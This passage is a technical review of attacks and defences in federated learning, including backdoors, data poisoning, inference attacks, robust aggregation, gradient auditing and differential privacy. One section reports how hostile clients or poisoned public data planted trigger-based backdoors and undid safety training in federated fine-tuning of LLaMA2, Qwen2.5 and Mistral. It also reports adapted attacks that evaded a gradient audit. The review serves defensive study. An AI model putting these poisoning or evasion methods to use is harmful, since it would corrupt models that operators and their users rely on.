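A single hostile upload raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in the next global model, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. An attacker who only altered its training data achieved nothing in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well on the image task as one who controlled 20% and only altered data. On the word task, eight hostile participants reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Reaching this by altering data alone took 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

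The backdoors faded as honest clients kept training, and those with common triggers faded fastest. One that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" still lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by unusual sentences lasted longer because embeddings made up 94% of the word model's parameters, and participants changed only the embeddings of words in their own text.

The image results give little evidence about how the model would treat green cars in general. Only the attacker had photos with the trigger, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photos.

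Sun, Kairouz and colleagues at Google responded with *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. The attack weakened once fewer than 1% of clients were hostile. With a hostile client in every round, limiting the size of updates to 3 stopped the attack and barely affected the main task, since about 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop it. Naseri and colleagues later found that backdoors on Reddit comments still had an accuracy of 60% to 70% under a limit of 10.

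Wang and colleagues then chose inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. They labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 did not contain, as trucks. They also kept the attacker's model within the size limit throughout training, so the server had nothing to shrink. With 0.5% to 1% of clients hostile, the attack planted the backdoor gradually over many rounds. The backdoor was weaker when honest clients also had correctly labelled examples, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples. Much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues is therefore about whether other clients' data can correct the model. A backdoor on rare inputs affects few people, which is a drawback for the attacker, although Wang and colleagues point out that those people may all belong to the same small group.

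### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on untargeted attacks has assumed far too many hostile clients, typically 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only alters data on the phones, and 0.01%, or 100,000 Gboard phones, for one who controls the training software.

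They base their argument on cost. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, and then avoid detection while keeping up with changes to the training software. Anyone able to do this could make more money by stealing passwords. An insider who could alter the app could probably control the server as well.

They tested such small fractions with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server picked 25 to 50 of them per round. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averaged the updates.

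| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Accuracy losses of nine and ten points from one client in 10,000 don't fit that description well. The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain, because a later section of the paper gives losses of about five points for altered data and two for crafted updates.

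The results for crafted updates have a further problem. Plain averaging puts no limit on an update's size, so an attacker could ruin the model in a single round by multiplying its update by an enormous number. The model survived only until the server selected a hostile client, and the researchers scored each run by its best accuracy in any round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them hostile, about one round in 200 would include an attacker. With 6,500 phones per round, as in Google's Japanese keyboard model, 48% of rounds would. Random selection therefore gives very little protection in a system of that size.

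When the server limited the size of updates, accuracy fell by less than one point on all three datasets, even with 1% of clients hostile. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, the loss stayed below five points. This supports the broader claim that untargeted attacks by a few phones are a modest danger to a server that takes this simple precaution. A small loss could still matter to a company with competitors, and it might go unnoticed because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been.

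*XFED* (2026) disputes the low fractions, arguing that malware, widespread software flaws or a compromised update could realistically capture a significant share of clients. In its attack, the captured clients don't need to communicate with each other. Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered a compromised app and judged it too costly, but they based their limits on surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of hacked phones.

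They found altered data completely ineffective against federations of organisations, even those using plain averaging. The tests assumed that the false records came from customers or patients, not from a bank or hospital attacking its partners. They dismiss a hostile member as unlikely because organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. That may well be right, but the tests didn't measure how much damage such a member could do.

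The 2026 study of federated learning in the wild by Chen and colleagues examined backdoors. It simulated 100 clients, between 1% and 10% of them hostile, and selected ten at random each round. The researchers compared ideal conditions, where clients had similar data and reliable devices, with practical ones, where data, computing power and connections varied. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds because the final round alone can reflect a brief peak.

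Several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On hospital records, the attack by Wang and colleagues kept working, while three others, including model replacement, did much worse. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular fraction of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same fraction. Several attacks on images and text remained strong.

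Chen and colleagues didn't allow attackers to enlarge their updates, arguing that this visibly harms accuracy. Model replacement depends on enlargement, so it performed poorly partly because of that rule. Chen and colleagues also left out their results on untargeted attacks, which they considered incomplete, while Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they differ on what counts as a practical attacker. Chen and colleagues' range of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for crafted updates.

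### Backdoors in federated language models

In a small federation, a single hostile member can be a third of the clients, a share that would be implausible for an attacker to control among phones.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing backdoor methods in a federation of ten clients, up to four of them hostile. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model (about 17 million rather than 6.7 billion for LLaMA2). Hostile clients enlarged their updates by a factor of only 1.2, since four clients already supply 40% of the average. One goal was to make the model write negatively whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and another to make it comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The table gives the range of success rates over the five methods when the server simply averaged the updates.

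| Model | Negative tone, no trigger | Negative tone, trigger | Jailbreak, no trigger | Jailbreak, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0–3% | 44–92% | 40–47% | 43–57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1–15% | 18–52% | 28–32% | 28–38% |
| Mistral | 0% | 7–38% | 45–64% | 38–46% |

The attacks on tone were true backdoors, although their success depended heavily on the model and method. The jailbreaks worked about as often without the trigger as with it, so the hostile clients seem to have weakened the models' safety training in general. The results include no success rate for a federation without attackers, but the jailbreak rates fell to 21% or less when a defence filtered out suspicious clients. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) had already described hostile clients who deliberately undo safety training by replacing their data with unsafe examples, which a program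 can generate. That work tested only Llama2. The models in both studies are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the success rates may not carry over to today's best models.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling any clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied clients that train honestly on public or crowd-sourced text that someone else has poisoned. Ten clients fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of meaningless letter pairs. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and every client had some of it, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

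The attack's success rate depended on how many clients had the poisoned data. At the same 10% poisoning rate, it was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four were. A single affected client's influence is diluted much as a single attacker's is. But someone who poisons a dataset that most clients download reaches all of them at once, without hacking a device or breaking a contract, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument doesn't apply.

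An attack's success also depends on how much of the model the clients can change. In the sketch-recognition tests by Perifanis and Pavlidis, clients trained only the last layer, about 1.3% of the parameters. A backdoor worked 21.9% of the time when 30% of clients were hostile, 31.3% when half were, and only 54.7% when all were. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. The last layer can respond to a trigger only through features that the frozen layers already produce, which probably explains why the backdoor didn't work more often even when every client was hostile.

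### Lasting changes and temporary reactions

A saboteur's main obstacle is that honest clients' updates tend to undo changes to the shared model. Some inference attacks depend on this correction. In a gradient ascent attack, the attacker raises the model's loss on a record that another client might have. If the loss falls again, the record is probably in another client's data. Because of the same correction, a saboteur does best with inputs that no other client has.

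Saboteurs and inference attackers also differ in when they need to succeed. A saboteur has to change the model that people eventually use, so a backdoor that fades after 20 rounds is useless if the operator releases the model after 200. An inference attacker can save the global models from those 20 rounds and analyse them long after the attack's effect on the model has disappeared.

An untargeted attacker aims to lower accuracy. Backdoor attackers and most inference attackers benefit from keeping it high, since a visible drop might lead the operator to investigate. The maliciously curious client described by Yue and colleagues is an exception, but it can stop tampering once it has the data it wants, and the model may then recover before anyone examines it.

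## What detects or limits each kind of attacker

Kerkouche and colleagues argue that active attacks are less practical than passive ones because defenders can detect them. Their argument has four premises.

1. An active attack leaves evidence of tampering.
2. Defenders can detect or prevent it without making the model less accurate.
3. For an attacker with a reputation to lose, discovery can easily cost more than the information is worth.
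4. A passive attacker follows the protocol and can analyse saved models offline, so nobody can detect it.

Some active attacks come from a server that alters the global model before sending it out. Cryptographic protocols can prevent this by letting clients verify how the server produced the model. This takes extra computation but doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The check doesn't detect a dishonest client's crafted updates, because a server that adds them up correctly would still pass.

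The method Kerkouche and colleagues use to trace a record through many combined updates can also identify clients that reverse their updates or use gradient ascent. The multi-task attacker described by Melis and colleagues is probably harder to recognise, because it trains on real photos, sends no malformed messages and differs from an honest client only in its second objective. Melis and colleagues thought an attack that makes the model learn extra features might be detectable, but they didn't test a way to detect it.

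Gomes and colleagues argue that passive attacks depend on overfitting, while active attacks also work on models that perform as well on new data as on their training data. This is a reason an attacker might accept the greater risk of detection that comes with an active attack. The distinction doesn't fully hold for property inference, since the passive attack by Melis and colleagues inferred authors' gender from a model that wasn't overfitted. It is more convincing for membership inference, which usually relies on the model responding differently to data it was trained on.

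In tests by Gomes and colleagues, the server was the attacker, and clients could usually detect it. One check raised an alarm if the model's accuracy on a client's own data fell by more than three standard deviations. About 85% or more of clients detected the new attribute attack this way. Another check compared the distribution of each neuron's weights with that of the previous round and detected almost every attack. The client could then restore the neuron's earlier weights, which made the attack no better than guessing.

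These results somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the researchers assumed the best possible threshold for the weight check. Tampering by another client would also be harder to detect, because averaging dilutes it and the multi-task attack builds up over many rounds.

The premise about reputation fits a federation of hospitals better than a federation of phones, where an attacker may be anonymous or able to rejoin under another identity. Partners who want to punish an attacker also have to show which client tampered and rule out an honest mistake.

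The premise that passive attackers avoid detection holds up best. However, a defender can add noise to limit what a passive attacker learns, even without detecting the attacker. Avoiding detection also does little to help an attacker if the model doesn't represent the property they want to find.

### What robust aggregation can filter out

Robust aggregation rules usually compare the clients' updates with one another. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

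Suppose six clients send changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0 for one parameter. The 3.0 comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients, and the 1.2 comes from a client training on a hidden second task. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end excludes the hospital's change and keeps the attacker's. The rule has worked as intended by limiting how far an outlier can move the model. The server cannot tell from these six numbers why a client sent its update or what it will do with the next global model.

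A passive attacker's update is genuine, so comparing updates can't expose it. An active attacker can often keep its updates within a filter's tolerance.

Mo and colleagues designed a rule called Angular Trimmed-mean specifically against active membership attacks. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and averages the angles for each update. It then discards the 2b updates with the largest averages, where b is a setting, and averages the remaining updates.

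For example, suppose five updates point at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30° and 90°. The average angles between each update and the other four are 37.5°, 30°, 27.5°, 30° and 75°, respectively. With b = 1, the server discards the updates at 90° and 0°. If only the update at 90° was hostile, the server has also discarded an honest one.

The table shows the accuracy of FedPoisonMIA, the attack that uses mislabelled records, when one client in ten was hostile and all clients had similar data.

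| Dataset | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Angular Trimmed-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 89.7% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 75.3% | 85.7% | 71.3% |
| STL10 | 90.0% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 | 93.3% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 78.6% |

Angular Trimmed-mean was the best of these rules on every dataset, but the attack still did far better than guessing. The rule also lowered the accuracy of gradient ascent by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mo and colleagues report that the global model was about as accurate under this rule as it would have been without attackers.

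The advantage of Angular Trimmed-mean was less consistent when clients had different mixes of classes. On FER2013, FedPoisonMIA reached 80.6% under Angular Trimmed-mean but only 76.6% under the median. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reached 62.3% under Angular Trimmed-mean and 61.0% under plain averaging.

The Texas100 results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. In a separate comparison of ways to choose the attacker's correctly labelled records, the standard version of FedPoisonMIA scored 88.4% under plain averaging and 88.0% under Angular Trimmed-mean. The settings may have differed, but in this comparison the defence barely reduced the attack's score.

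### Defences that increased leakage

Angular Trimmed-mean had little effect on a passive client's attack when all clients had similar data. But when clients held different mixes of FER2013 classes, the attack's accuracy was 68.6% under Angular Trimmed-mean, up from 58.0% under plain averaging. This could be because the rule excludes clients with unusual data, so the model fits the remaining clients' records more closely.

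Yue and colleagues found a similar problem with image reconstruction. They tested ten clients training on small pictures of digits and clothing, and report that a badly chosen defence can improve the reconstructed images by 10% to 15%. They give two main reasons why robust aggregation can do this. It can slow training, which keeps the errors large and the gradients informative, and it can exclude some clients' updates, which leaves fewer images mixed together in the total.

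Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one client's update. An attacker who subtracts one global model from the next sees that client's contribution alone, much as a server would without secure aggregation. Krum also reduced the model's accuracy on digits from 82.0% to 59.2% when the attacker was passive.

Slow training can't explain every case. When the attacker reversed its updates on the clothing pictures, the Divide and Conquer rule raised the model's accuracy from 45.6% to 60.9%, yet Yue and colleagues cite it as an example of a defence that can make reconstruction easier. Under the same attack, the median rule raised accuracy by almost as much but made reconstruction harder. An operator therefore can't judge privacy from how well a defence protects accuracy.

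When honest clients added random noise, reconstruction errors were lower during the first 20 rounds than without it, which Yue and colleagues attribute to slower training. Later in training, strong noise made reconstruction harder.

In the first round, the attack's typical error was 0.29 on digits and 0.33 on clothing. A 15% improvement would lower the clothing error to 0.28, which is still a poor match if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacker also used a pretrained image generator, so a lower error may partly mean that the picture looks more like a typical digit or shirt.

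Dropout is a common remedy for overfitting that switches off randomly chosen features at each training step, but it strengthened a passive attack. When Melis and colleagues increased the probability of switching off a feature from 0.1 to 0.9, the AUC for inferring where authors came from rose from 0.94 to 0.99. They attribute this to dropout making the remaining features more informative. Sharing only 10% of each gradient, another simple defence, lowered the AUC on the same task from 0.93 to 0.84.

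### Auditing the clients' gradients

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) proposes that a trusted server test each client directly instead of comparing updates. The method suits federations of about five to fifty organisations.

1. In each round, the server uses a secret key to choose a test batch of 16 records, which no client can predict.
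2. The server computes the gradient on this batch for the current global model and reduces it to a short checksum.
3. Each client performs the same calculation on its copy of the model and returns its own checksum.
4. The server flags any client whose checksum differs by more than a set tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because different processors and software round numbers differently. The server therefore rounds the gradient's entries, groups them into blocks of 256 and computes a code for each block. A single changed entry changes the code for its block. On four different machines, honest results differed in at most 3.2% of blocks, whereas results from an attacker that had altered the model to run a GAN attack differed in 89%. Kuehne-Schlinkert set the tolerance at 5%.

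Results from GPUs differed from those from CPUs in 1.6% to 86.8% of blocks, so clients have to run the test on a CPU.

The checksum caught every instance of two active attacks, one based on a GAN and the other on gradient ascent, with no false positives. The main tests used five clients training on CIFAR-10. Detection remained perfect with up to 50 clients, even when 40% of them were hostile. The server compares each client with a calculation it does itself, so hostile clients can't shift the standard by acting together, as they can with robust aggregation. The audit took the server 32 milliseconds per round.

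A match shows that a client can compute the requested gradient on the model it received, but not what else it computed, which labels it trained on or how it produced its update. The attackers in the tests with a perfect score answered using a model they had already altered, which helps explain that score. Adapted versions of both attacks evaded the audit every time. Kuehne-Schlinkert suggests that closing this gap would take proof of what the client computed, using special hardware or cryptography, which would add overhead.

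A passive attacker doesn't alter the model, so the model's checksum always matches. Kuehne-Schlinkert tried to detect the attacker from the extra time its analysis takes. Comparing a client with its own past failed completely, because an attacker that is always slow matches its own history. Comparing clients with one another worked in ideal conditions, but the test flagged half of the honest clients when simulated network delays varied by 200 milliseconds. Delays on the two real long-distance connections in the study varied by only about 2.5 milliseconds. But even on one idle computer, identical runs produced anywhere from zero to four false alarms among 16 honest clients.

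The audit is also poor at identifying an attacker's goal. It labels a client as an inference attacker if its answers are repeatedly slow, and as a saboteur if its checksum is wrong but its timing looks normal. The GAN attack added too little time to stand out, so the audit labelled 15 of the 16 inference attackers it caught as saboteurs. Detecting the tampering may be enough to enforce a contract that forbids it, but the other members wouldn't know that someone had tried to learn about their data.

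### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn whether or not anyone detects the attack. It compares training with a particular record and training without it. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

P(outcome in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S, without the record) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For membership inference, let S be all the outcomes that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

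TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table gives the highest true-positive rate this bound allows when δ is negligible.

| ε | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 8 | No limit | No limit | 29.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 1 limits an attacker to identifying at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100%, so this bound does not limit the attacker.

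Even ε = 1 allows fairly high accuracy on a balanced test. Bai and colleagues cite an upper bound on TPR − FPR:

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a membership inference attacker's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.46, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73%. Nasr and colleagues' passive client reached about the same accuracy among four participants on CIFAR-100 with no protection. But to reach 73% at ε = 1, an attacker would have to wrongly flag 27% of non-members. The guarantee is therefore much more useful against an attacker who needs to be sure about a particular person.

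These limits apply to active attackers as well as passive ones. The usual method caps the size of each record's gradient, or of each client's whole update, and adds enough noise to hide a contribution of the maximum size. Suppose the cap is 1 and a gradient ascent attack increases the size of a target record's gradient from 0.2 to 40. The record still contributes no more than 1, which the noise is already large enough to hide. The attack may become more accurate, but not beyond the bound.

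The guarantee depends on who adds the noise. If each honest client adds enough alone, the guarantee holds even against a dishonest server. If the server adds the noise, the guarantee covers curious clients, who see only the noisy model, but not the server. If every client adds a share, hostile clients can leave theirs out. If two of ten clients did this, the total noise would be about 11% smaller, so the honest clients would have to add extra noise in advance to compensate. ε must also account for every round that the attacker observes.

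If honest clients add the noise that differential privacy requires, no preparation can take an attack past the limit set by ε. Gomes and colleagues describe differential privacy as ineffective against active attacks, partly because an attacker can prepare for noisy versions of the target record, but this doesn't refute the guarantee. If an attack succeeds despite the noise, either ε was too large to rule it out or the guarantee covered something other than what the attacker wanted to know.

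### Why protecting records doesn't hide group properties

A guarantee for individual records limits how much one record can affect the outcome, but a property may involve hundreds of records. Suppose 300 of a client's 1,000 photos show people with glasses. To hide this, the outcome would have to stay much the same if all 300 were replaced. ε grows in proportion to the number of records replaced, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for one photo becomes ε = 300 for the group, which provides no protection.

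The same problem arises when a hospital holds several records for one patient. With five records, ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 5 for the patient, and the bound then sets no limit at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A client-level guarantee covers everything one client contributes. Melis and colleagues note that in theory this limits all of their attacks, including property inference. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) makes the same distinction for organisations. The share of a hospital's patients with a certain diagnosis, or the default rate among a bank's borrowers, is sensitive information about the organisation and needs protection at that level.

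A client-level guarantee still doesn't hide facts about the federation as a whole. If 30% of the emails at every company are negative in tone, removing one company's emails hardly changes the overall share. An attacker may be able to estimate that share without learning much about any one company.

### The cost in accuracy

Client-level protection is hardest to achieve in small federations. If updates have a maximum size of 1 and equal weights, one client among 10,000 can move the average by at most 0.0001, but one among ten can move it by up to 0.1. Hiding a client's contribution therefore takes 1,000 times as much noise in the smaller federation's average.

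In 2019, Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier with client-level protection. Training failed for every number of participants they tested, up to 30. They expected reasonable accuracy only with thousands of participants.

More recent results are better for some federations. Rangwala and colleagues ran tests with 96 organisations at a strict ε of 0.99. A network trained from scratch still did no better than guessing, but when the organisations trained only a small final part of an existing network, it kept 85% of its unprotected accuracy on images and 81% on text.

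Rangwala and colleagues also studied federations whose members send updates to regional servers, which forward only the combined updates. A member in a large region needs less noise, because its neighbours' noise helps hide it from anyone who sees only the regional total. Adjusting the noise to the region improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on images and 12 on text for the same worst-case protection, but made no difference when all regions were equally exposed. The neighbours' noise does not protect a member from the regional server, which sees each member's update.

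Client-level protection is still difficult in very small federations. Kuehne-Schlinkert reports that client-level noise prevented training with five industrial partners. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) used five clients per round and rejected client-level protection because it would have produced an unusably large ε. In larger federations, the server's random choice of clients adds some protection because an observer doesn't know whether a particular client took part. This benefit almost disappears with so few clients.

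*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that client-level noise does less harm when each client has more records. Splitting the same total among more clients lowered accuracy. Adding new hospitals with many patients should therefore help, but dividing one hospital into ten departments would not.

Record-level protection is easier to achieve, though it can also have a large downside. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured this downside on the Texas100 hospital records, using a centrally trained model and a passive membership attack based on the loss.

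| Protection | Model's accuracy on new records | AUC of the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.79 |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

At ε = 8, the attack did little better than guessing, even though the differential privacy bound does not meaningfully limit it for most false-positive rates of interest. Weak guarantees can therefore provide useful protection in practice. But the test covered only one simple attack, and a stronger one could do better without violating the guarantee.

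Bai and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Naseri and colleagues in which noise added by the server reduced the accuracy of passive and active membership attacks on CIFAR-100 from 75% to 52%, but also lowered the model's performance by about 16%. This is good evidence that the noise also protects against a known active attack. The performance loss could be smaller for a federation that adapts an existing model.

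### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not protect against an attacking client, because clients receive the global model either way. Yue and colleagues left cryptographic protection out of their tests for this reason.

Secure aggregation can hinder defenses against active clients, because the median rule, Krum and Angular Trimmed-mean all require access to each client's update separately. Kerkouche and colleagues knew of only two robust methods that work with secure aggregation. Both require clients to send only the sign of each entry in the update, which slows training.

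The gradient audit should avoid this conflict because the server can verify the checksums without seeing the updates. Kerkouche and colleagues' method for identifying saboteurs also works on totals, but only if different clients take part in different rounds.

Secure aggregation helps more when combined with differential privacy. If the server sees only the total from 100 clients, each client can add noise a tenth as large as it would need alone, because the clients' independent noise adds up to the full amount. A curious client then faces almost the same noise, since it can subtract only its own share. Bai and colleagues describe a system that combines the two methods this way with little loss of accuracy.
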